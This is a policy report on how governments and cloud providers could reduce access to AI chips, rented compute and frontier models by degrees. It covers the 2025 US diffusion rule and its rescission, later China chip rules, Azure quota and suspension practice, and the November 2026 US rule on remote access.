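# Reducing access to AI computing power and frontier models by degrees

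## What can be reduced by degrees, and how the methods are judged

Graded reduction, or throttling, means cutting a supply in steps rather than all at once. Governments and companies can throttle both AI compute and access to frontier models. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, which customers buy as chips or rent from a cloud provider. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Most customers reach them through an API, an interface that passes their requests to a model on the developer's servers.

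AI computing power and frontier models each come from a few suppliers. The United States holds about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025). The paper suggests that mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier models on their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US foreign-policy institute, argued that foreign demand for American chips, data centres and models gives Washington leverage over states that have not picked a side.

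### Access in exchange for restraint

Several researchers have proposed building that leverage into an international agreement. States would give up developing frontier AI, or accept limits on it, in return for access to compute or models. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, asked whether rivals in AI might strike a similar bargain: "some technology sharing in return for some restraint".

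Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment of sharing in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They use "benefit sharing" for any effort to speed up international access to AI's economic or social benefits, whether through compute, models or money. Among other options, they suggest making access conditional on joining international agreements, including the parts that reduce risk.

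*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this in a full draft agreement. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and offer members AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In a follow-up post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team called access to the coalition's computing clusters a natural incentive; states outside the coalition would get no chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a jointly owned cluster that would train a frontier model, after which its chips would go to licensed bodies in participating states.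 *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes an older idea, an international body that acquires or develops AI systems and distributes them to people whom the market serves badly.

Suppose a member breaks such an agreement by filing reports late or turning away an inspector, which is far less serious than secretly training a banned model. If the supplier responds by ending all access, it has nothing left to withhold after a worse breach, and it hurts people who had no part in this one. Dennis and colleagues warn that sudden withdrawal can leave a country that had planned around the promised benefits more vulnerable than it was before. A partial cut is also easier to reverse if the accusation proves wrong.

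There are also arguments against reducing access by degrees. A small cut may hurt the offender less than the breach benefits it, and a slow series of cuts gives it time to find another supplier. Mild penalties are also tempting to misuse. Dennis and colleagues describe how a state could come to rely on foreign AI for its public services and then face threats to revoke access unless it adopts certain policies. To the recipient, a supplier that can cut access gradually may seem more dangerous than one whose only option is a full cutoff it doesn't dare to use.

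### What the proposals say about losing access

Little has been written about reducing access by degrees. Dennis and colleagues note that suppliers can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needed, and they want commitment and accountability mechanisms to stop suppliers from reneging. They do not say how much suppliers should reduce access for a given breach.

Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, comes closest to listing what can be reduced by degrees. A US supplier could offer models one to three generations behind its best, restrict how fast a model runs or how many copies run in parallel, share compute only for running existing models, or keep the power to cut off an API at any time. Justen presents these as ways to share benefits without losing a technological lead, and does not rank them by severity or link them to violations. He also notes that the easier a benefit is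 to revoke, the more the recipient has to trust the supplier. One remedy he suggests is to proceed in small, reversible steps. For instance, China might halt a frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word.

The MIRI team does set out graduated steps, but they are coercive measures: sanctions, then cyber interdiction, then seizing or disabling hardware. A state that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two expectations in the literature about what follows a violation. Either states respond as they do under other treaties, with sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, or they jointly hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding one. Finke focuses instead on loosening limits,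 through a ceiling on training that rises in gradual steps as agreed conditions are met.

Other texts leave the matter open. Article VII of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) commits parties, without conditions, to work in good faith towards distributing AI's benefits globally. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its research questions what recourse states would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke a deal. None of these proposals combines smaller quotas, slower service, older models and licensed chips into a single graduated series of responses.

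### Four methods, and what stays with the supplier

A quota caps how much compute a country or customer may buy or rent in a period. A rate limit caps the requests or text that a customer may send through a model service per minute, day or week. A supplier can also keep its newest model for itself or chosen users and offer other customers an older generation. Licensed chips would work fully only while they held an unexpired licence. In a design called offline licensing, the chip could check its licence without a network connection.

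These methods differ most in what the supplier still controls after the customer has paid. With rented compute and API access, the provider keeps the hardware and the model, and can slow the service one day and restore it the next. Lowering a purchase quota for chips limits future shipments but leaves the chips already delivered running, so the customer feels the cut only as its needs grow and its old chips wear out or fall behind. Suppliers have the least control over published model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone with enough hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it.

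Licensing is meant to let a supplier cut off a chip the customer already has, as it could a service, by declining to renew the license. When a supplier instead withholds newer generations of models, the recipient may be unable to tell how far behind its model is. Without some way to check, the supplier could reduce access like this without announcing it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) includes a duty to share one's best-performing models among the hypothetical rules that its verification methods should be able to check.

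### Measuring chips: total processing performance

A quota on chips needs a unit, since a count of chips would treat a fast one and a slow one alike. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which combines the speed of a chip's calculations with the length of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The formula also multiplies by bit length because chips process short numbers faster than long ones. A chip that performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations therefore gets the same score at either length.

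Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rounds the speed to 990 trillion and gets 15,840. The draft would require monitoring for any cluster above 253,440 TPP, the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025.

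TPP scores can be added across different makes of chip, so one ceiling can cover a mixed purchase. An allowance of one million TPP would cover 63 H100s, and a supplier could lower it one chip at a time. The US diffusion rule of 2025 set its country quotas in TPP. But TPP leaves out memory and the speed of connections between chips, so two clusters with equal scores can perform quite differently in practice.

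### Six questions for judging a reduction

The first criterion is how small a method's steps can be. A provider can cut a rate limit by a few per cent, whereas an off-switch can only be on or off. The second is who decides. A company can act alone on its own service, a government can order it to act, and some designs would require several states to consent, which makes abuse harder and a quick response less likely.

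Reversibility has two parts. The first is how soon a cut takes effect and how soon the supplier can undo it. Restoring an account may take minutes, but restoring a chip supply takes much longer because the customer still has to install the chips somewhere. Finke, citing the research group Epoch AI, says the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. The second part is what the recipient keeps during the cut, whether chips, downloaded models or work already done with them.

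Where a measure has been in force, its resistance to evasion can be judged from the record of whether targeted parties kept the benefit anyway, when, and on what scale. Measures that exist only as designs have no such record, so assessing them depends on engineering judgement. The last criterion is harm to parties other than the target. A cut aimed at a ministry may also affect hospitals and small firms that use the same cloud, and the supplier may lose customers in countries that were never targeted.

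### How ready the methods are

The taxonomy *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them. Seven of the 20 enforce rules, while the others monitor or verify.

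Ansari rates cloud access control as deployable now. Providers already suspend accounts and restrict how many AI chips a customer may use, although they cannot restrict hardware that the customer owns. Export controls get the same rating, although circumvention is documented. Licensing of large training runs is also rated deployable now if it relies on paperwork and reporting, but hardware-enforced licensing still requires R&D. Ansari considers monitoring of chip factories and restrictions on chipmaking equipment deployable too, and rates comprehensive control of chip production as near-term.

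The ratings are lower for methods enforced in the chip. Built-in off-switches and remote slowing or disablement both require R&D. Ansari also calls the remote methods politically speculative, since many states would refuse to give a foreign authority that power. Limits on how fast chips exchange data are near-term if imposed from outside, by capping the size of clusters, and speculative if built into the chip. Ansari repeats an estimate that the main on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

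Ansari alone made these assessments from published work, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. They measure whether a mechanism can be built and give little indication of how finely it can be adjusted. Still, they divide the four methods fairly clearly. Quotas and limits on rented compute use administrative tools that exist today, while licensed chips do not yet exist in a suitable form. Withholding a model generation needs no special hardware, so it falls outside the taxonomy.

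### What eight agreement proposals include

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the technical measures in eight proposals. Four set out limits on AI development: the MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The other four, which deal mainly with verification, are by Wasil and colleagues, Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart.

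| Measure | Proposals (of 8) | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data transfer between chips | 5 | Al Ramiah; Scher and colleagues; Aguirre; Harack; Scher and Thiergart |
| Shut-off switches | 4 | Scher and colleagues; Miotti; Aguirre; Scher and Thiergart |
| Offline licensing | 3 | Al Ramiah; Harack; Scher and Thiergart |
| Limits on calculation speed or precision | 2 | Scher and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
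| Restrictions on cloud access for non-members | 1 | Scher and colleagues |

Scher and Thiergart's entries should count for less than the rest, because their paper is a catalogue of up to a hundred options. Without that paper, offline licensing appears in two proposals, and only Al Ramiah and colleagues combine it with limits on development. Cloud restrictions, which providers could apply today, appear in one proposal, which aims them at states outside the agreement rather than at members in partial breach. The comparison covers only technical feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detecting a violation and don't say what response should follow, or how strong it would have to be to deter the next violation.

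## Country quotas for AI chips: the US diffusion rule of 2025 and what followed

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released a rule that would have capped the number of advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, so the quotas never took effect. The rule is still the most detailed public example of how a government could raise or lower chip supply country by country.

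### Who could buy how much

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with different terms for three groups of countries. Eighteen partners faced no limit on quantity: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Exporters could expect a refusal for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Every other country got a quota. A buyer's nationality mattered as well as its location, so BIS would treat the German subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

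Each capped country could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million between 2025 and 2027. BIS would normally approve licences up to that total and refuse them beyond it. A country that used up its allowance in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the total. A government that gave the US government certain assurances could have its ceiling raised by up to 100%. According to the White House, in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these meant aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

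The basic allowance of 790 million TPP is equivalent to 49,901 H100s, which would cost about $1.25 billion, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Two routes let buyers get chips outside the national ceiling. The first was an exemption for small orders. Each buyer in a capped country could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted a corporate group as a single buyer and wanted advance notice of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The White House expected most orders to qualify, particularly those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. Thirty organisations using the exemption in full would have imported as much in one year as the national ceiling allowed in three.

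The second route was for authorised companies that met security and reporting standards. Firms from partner countries could apply for worldwide status, which let them place up to 7% of their AI computing power in any one capped country and up to 25% in all capped countries combined. American firms also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Other firms could apply country by country, and their allowance rose every quarter until 2027.

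| Allowance | Million TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| Capped country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Capped country with full government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 |
| Nationally authorised company, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

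A single authorised company could thus obtain more than six times its host country's ordinary ceiling. In return, it had to account for its chips twice a year, submit to audits, and meet detailed requirements, such as having no windows in the server area. If it broke the terms, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide and deny it further chips. BIS could also revoke the status if either government ended the arrangement between them. That clause and the extra allowance for assurances were the closest the rule came to tying supply to a government's conduct.

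The rule also covered model weights. Exporting the weights of the most advanced unpublished models would have required a licence, which BIS would normally have refused to recipients with headquarters outside the partner countries. CSIS gives the threshold as 10^26 training operations. Published weights were exempt, and so were unpublished models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved. Authorised companies could still have sold access to models through an API, so a customer in Warsaw could have used a frontier model without being able to hold a copy of its weights.

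### How a lower ceiling would have worked

BIS could have set the ceiling at any level, though the rule scheduled no reductions. A 10% cut would have lowered a country's allowance by 79 million TPP, or about 5,000 H100s.

The effect of lowering a country's ceiling depends on how many chips it has already imported. If a country has imported 30,000 H100s under a ceiling of 50,000, lowering the ceiling to 40,000 halves what it can still buy, from 20,000 chips to 10,000. Lowering it to 30,000 stops new licences. Any further cut has no effect, because the 30,000 chips are already in the country and still running. Small orders would also continue unless BIS separately ended their exemption.

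The rule did contain one ready-made step for reducing a country's access. If a country had earned the full doubling of its quota and then withdrew its assurances, its quota would presumably have fallen from 100,000 H100s back to 50,000. A country that had already bought 70,000 could have kept them all but bought no more under the quota.

A fixed ceiling also becomes more restrictive over time, because buyers without a quota can keep adding newer chips. CSIS calculated that the 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or 13,200 GB300s, in total computing power. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, the same allowance would be worth about half as much by 2027, relative to the chips then on sale.

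### Why the rule was never enforced

BIS wanted American technology to spread without letting adversaries build frontier models on it. In the rule's preamble, it argued that advanced models could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The White House added that the rule would thwart smuggling, raise security standards abroad and keep frontier training in the United States. CSIS saw the quotas as Washington's admission that it could not police every data centre. Limiting the number of spare chips worldwide would reduce how many could reach China.

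Chip and cloud companies objected at once. NVIDIA, which sells most of the chips in question, complained of "a 200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" that would control technology already found in gaming PCs. The claim about gaming PCs was overstated, because the rule let exporters send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to capped countries without an ordinary licence. Glueck (2025), of the cloud company Oracle, called the plan highly complex and "wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*. Both companies had sales at stake. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably push it over the 7% limit for a single country.

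The objections from capped countries were more about status. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 EU member states under the cap, including Poland, Portugal and Greece. Members of the Parliament said sorting EU countries into tiers endangered the single market. In a joint statement, European Commissioners Virkkunen and Šefčovič described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". In Poland, the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski interpreted the rule as a message to capped countries to forget about building their own superintelligence, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025).

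CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. But the rule would have helped some capped countries. Exports of any advanced chip to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence, and countries there would have gained the small-order exemption and a published allowance. CSIS worried more that capped countries would respond by building their own suppliers or turning to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If so, a quota would gradually weaken the leverage it was meant to give the US.

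On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, for much the same reasons the critics had given. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement.

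Some critics of the rule wanted to change it rather than scrap it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that some form of country tiers was still the best option, with better terms for India, Israel and Poland and more effort against smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, favoured keeping something like a cap for countries that could overtake the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, while making small quantities of chips easy to buy elsewhere. Either version would have applied quotas to fewer countries and so offended fewer allies.

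### Selling China the older chip

The next quota applied to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse licences to export advanced data-centre chips there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, so a limit on TPP alone would not have been enough.

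Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained unavailable. CSIS's conversion implies a score of about 36,000 for a B200, well over the limit. Selling an older chip while withholding the newest is itself a graded measure, because the customer still gets useful hardware but needs more chips and electricity for the same work. The diffusion rule had treated some older hardware even more leniently. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) pointed out that Nvidia's weaker H20 did not count against a country's cap at all.

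The January 2026 rule also capped total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States for use there. If American customers had received 400,000 H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 200,000, four times the ordinary ceiling for a capped country under the diffusion rule. An exporter had to show that its sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using them remotely.

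Unlike a fixed ceiling, a percentage like this adjusts automatically, but it depends on what American customers buy, not on how China behaves. The allowance would probably stop growing as Americans moved to newer chips and ordered fewer H200s, whether or not Washington intended to tighten supply then.

The rule let BIS apply pressure by degrees through the performance limit, the percentage and the decision on each application. It could change any of these quickly. US law exempts export rules of this kind from the usual public notice and waiting period, and this one took effect the day it was published. The January change loosened the restrictions, but the same procedure would let BIS tighten them just as quickly.

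### A draft with new thresholds, and a gap in the old rule

The replacement that BIS had promised in 2025 reached only the draft stage, and Commerce sent the draft to other agencies in late February 2026. Like the diffusion rule, it would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but it sorted orders mainly by size. The market research firm TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced a fairly simple review. The host government would have had to take part if one company owned more than 200,000 of the chips in one country. The United States would have approved such exports only to allies that made strict security commitments and matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

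These thresholds were much higher than they look beside those of 2025. By CSIS's conversion, 1,000 GB300s equal about 3,800 H100s, and 200,000 equal some 760,000, or fifteen times the old national ceiling. Reaching the upper threshold would also have started negotiations between governments, whereas BIS would have started refusing licenses at the 2025 ceiling. That would have given Washington more room to bargain with each government, but left each government less sure of how many chips it could get.

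On 13 March 2026, a government website showed that Commerce had withdrawn the draft rule without giving a reason (Freifeld, *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, 2026). An administration official told Bloomberg Government that discussions of the proposal had been preliminary (*US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. The diffusion rule moved that requirement into its new worldwide licensing section. When BIS stopped enforcing the new section, exporters began asking whether the old requirement had gone too. BIS answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) that the requirement still applied to sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate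 parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the company operated.

A supplier that lifts one restriction in a hurry can loosen another by accident. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that officials disagreed over whether this had happened, and that Chinese firms might have been able to buy Blackwell chips abroad without licences in the meantime. BIS says the licence requirement never lapsed, but sellers were unsure enough to ask.

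The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule removed most of it, including the control on model weights. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the new rule deals mainly with Chinese companies renting restricted chips abroad. The new rule also restored earlier licence requirements for a range of countries and, citing the risk of diversion, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries covered. Buyers in those five countries are exempt if they have an American parent company. Malaysia, which CSIS had expected to suffer most from a quota, now faces case-by-case licensing with no published limit. This gives BIS at least as much discretion as a quota would and makes it harder for Malaysian buyers to plan.

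### What a quota can undo

In principle, a quota is easy to change. BIS suspended the diffusion rule with a press release, although formally repealing it took another 18 months. Tightening controls would have taken longer than suspending them. Companies had four months to comply, and shipments in transit on 15 May 2025 could still arrive under the old terms until 16 June. Once the system was running, licences for these chips would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four, so BIS could have regularly reconsidered them and let them expire without having to revoke them.

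A country feels the effects of a change in its quota much later. If it has just filled a large data centre, it may not notice a lower limit for a year or more. Restoring the quota may not help any sooner, since a manufacturer with a waiting list may have sold the chips to someone else by then.

Under the diffusion rule, a company that lost its authorisation could no longer use it to import chips, but the listed penalties did not include returning chips it already had. The May 2026 guidance was more explicit. "Until further notice", legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing their chips if their activities otherwise complied with export rules. That wording lets BIS change the policy later but gives it no means of switching a chip off.

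A quota is therefore better suited to a long dispute than to a sudden one. At Epoch's rate of improvement, a country that could buy no new chips would, after about two years, have chips with half the performance of the latest ones. It would lose little in the first few months, when a government responding to a treaty violation would most want an effect. The advantage of this slowness is that hospitals, universities and companies that had no part in the violation keep the computing power they already depend on.

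### How many chips reach China anyway

Nobody had to comply with the diffusion rule, so there is no record of evasion. The closest evidence comes from the older ban on selling advanced chips to China. CNAS wrote in April 2025 that smuggling was giving China illegal access to these chips and eroding the American lead. The number of chips smuggled is much less certain, and the published figures are based on different kinds of evidence.

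In a June 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on indirect evidence such as press reports. The following month, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in three months, citing sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. That would amount to 40,000 H100s at the $25,000 per chip implied by CSIS's costing, but the newspaper found that many of the chips were newer, more expensive models, so the true number was probably lower.

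Court cases give the smallest figures for diverted chips. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. That is about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each, and it covers only one group that investigators caught. Nvidia had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different things. The prosecution figure is a minimum for one network, the newspaper's total is a minimum for one quarter, and Grunewald and Fist tried to estimate a whole year, including smuggling nobody had seen. Nvidia's denial is hard to reconcile with the other three. The width of the CNAS range matters for judging quotas, because 10,000 smuggled chips a year would equal a fifth of one capped country's three-year allowance, while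 140,000 would equal nearly three such allowances every year, enough to cancel out a modest cut. All of these figures predate the January 2026 rule, so they are no evidence of whether legal sales of H200s have reduced the demand for smuggled chips.

A national quota might have resisted smuggling somewhat better than an outright ban on one destination. Licensed chips smuggled out of a capped country would still have counted against its allowance, which would have given its government a reason to care where they went. BIS also required companies applying for national authorisation to explain how they would verify that their chips had stayed in the country. The rule suggested measuring how long signals took to travel to secure servers nearby.

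## Limits on rented computing power: cloud suspensions and the US rule of November 2026

A cloud provider, unlike a government that sets chip quotas, can reduce the computing power a customer is already using. Large providers already ration AI chips for commercial reasons. In 2025, Microsoft also cut services to two customers in political disputes, an Indian oil refiner and an Israeli military unit. In November 2026, the US government restricted chip supplies to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

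### How Azure limits its customers

Microsoft routinely limits how much computing power customers can rent on Azure, its cloud platform, according to its public documentation. A customer holds one or more subscriptions, each with its own quotas. Azure measures these quotas in virtual processors, which are shares of the ordinary processors in every machine, including machines with AI chips. In each region, a subscription has one limit for all its machines together and another for each family of machines. The customer can start a new machine only if it fits within both limits.

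Azure's standard server with eight H100s has 96 virtual processors. A quota of 960 virtual processors for that server family therefore allows ten servers, or 80 H100s, and Microsoft could lower the quota one server at a time. Starting quotas depend on the type of subscription, and new customers often get none for the most powerful AI machines. Customers can apply online for more. Microsoft approves some requests automatically and passes others to its support staff, who can refuse them. An approved quota permits a customer to rent servers but does not guarantee that any chips will be available. Microsoft's documentation compares it to a credit limit.

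Azure checks the quota when a customer starts a machine, so lowering the quota would probably not affect machines that are already running. To reduce current use, Microsoft has to suspend something, such as the customer's subscription. When Microsoft disables a subscription, Azure shuts down the virtual machines and makes the stored data read-only. The subscription can stay disabled for up to 90 days, depending on its type, before Azure deletes it.

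Under Microsoft's standard subscription agreement, a suspension should cover the smallest necessary part of the service and last only as long as the reason for it. Microsoft wrote these terms with unpaid bills and abuse in mind, and large customers negotiate their own. Still, the terms let a provider reduce service in steps, by refusing to raise a quota, lowering it, disabling one subscription or disabling all of them.

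### Nayara Energy: eight days without email

Nayara Energy runs a refinery in Gujarat with about 8% of India's refining capacity, and supplies more than 6,000 filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of it. On 18 July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. On 22 July, Microsoft suspended services to the company. The refinery kept running, but employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara said it had also lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full.

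Microsoft itself decided to suspend the services, based on its reading of the European sanctions. Nayara argued that neither American nor Indian law required an American company to cut off an Indian one, and announced on 28 July that it had gone to the Delhi High Court. Two days later, its lawyers told the court that Microsoft had restored the services. The case ended without a judgment on whether Microsoft had the right to suspend them.

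Nayara lost access to office software rather than AI chips, but a provider controls access to both through customer accounts. Microsoft did not need to recover any hardware to cut Nayara off, and it restored the accounts within days once it decided to. By then, Nayara had already turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for email.

### An Israeli military unit loses part of its service

The second suspension was more selective. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, and on 15 August the company announced a review by an outside law firm.

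On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft had disabled particular subscriptions belonging to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. The ministry's other contracts continued, as did Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Smith gave no date for restoring the disabled services.

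Microsoft again made the decision itself, this time under its own terms of service and after protests by employees. It announced the decision 50 days after the first report. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the report, and sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli official told reporters that the cut had not damaged the military's operational capabilities. The official had reason to play down the loss, but the claim is plausible if the recordings had already been moved.

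### Why renting was outside the export rules

Before November 2026, the US government had little control over who rented American chips abroad. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A foreign data centre could therefore rent chips remotely to customers in countries where shipping the chips would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

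TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to Chinese technology giants. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) says only that the company is suspected of selling such access. Rentals of this kind may have been lawful at the time. Morrison Foerster call the new rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements significant but contestable.

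### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS filed its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November. An interim final rule has legal force while the agency is still collecting comments. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know it will rent out a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

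The threshold is 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s or, by CSIS's conversion, 200 Nvidia GB300s. It applies to a single data centre or to several networked to work as one. This much computing power is small by frontier standards. At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling model weights. They could reach 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, in under six weeks.

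Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including whether anyone from the listed countries directly or indirectly owns any part of them. The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because BIS does not think they pose the same security threat.

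Morrison Foerster and AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, give the main dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving covered customers must have a licence or stop |

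Under the rule, a data centre that misses the February deadline and carries on will "face future export restrictions". This threat is strongest against an operator that is still expanding, because one that already has all the chips it needs would lose less, at least until it wanted to replace them.

The threshold has only one step, since a rental either needs a licence or doesn't. BIS has more discretion over licence applications, which it will consider case by case. It could presumably approve a certain volume for a customer and a smaller volume the next time, though the rule contains no schedule for such reductions.

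BIS also lists measures that countries tolerating evasion may face: import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the US export control system, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the companies involved. These measures differ greatly in severity, so Washington could respond by degrees. But BIS doesn't say which failures would lead to which measure, so a government can't predict which measure a minor lapse would bring.

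### A dispute in Washington and warnings to customers

The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Commerce Department, wrote the rule and directed its release, according to Commerce's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the White House had overruled Commerce. TechSpot reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months. Although a government may be able to restrict rented compute overnight once it decides to, the decision took months in this case.

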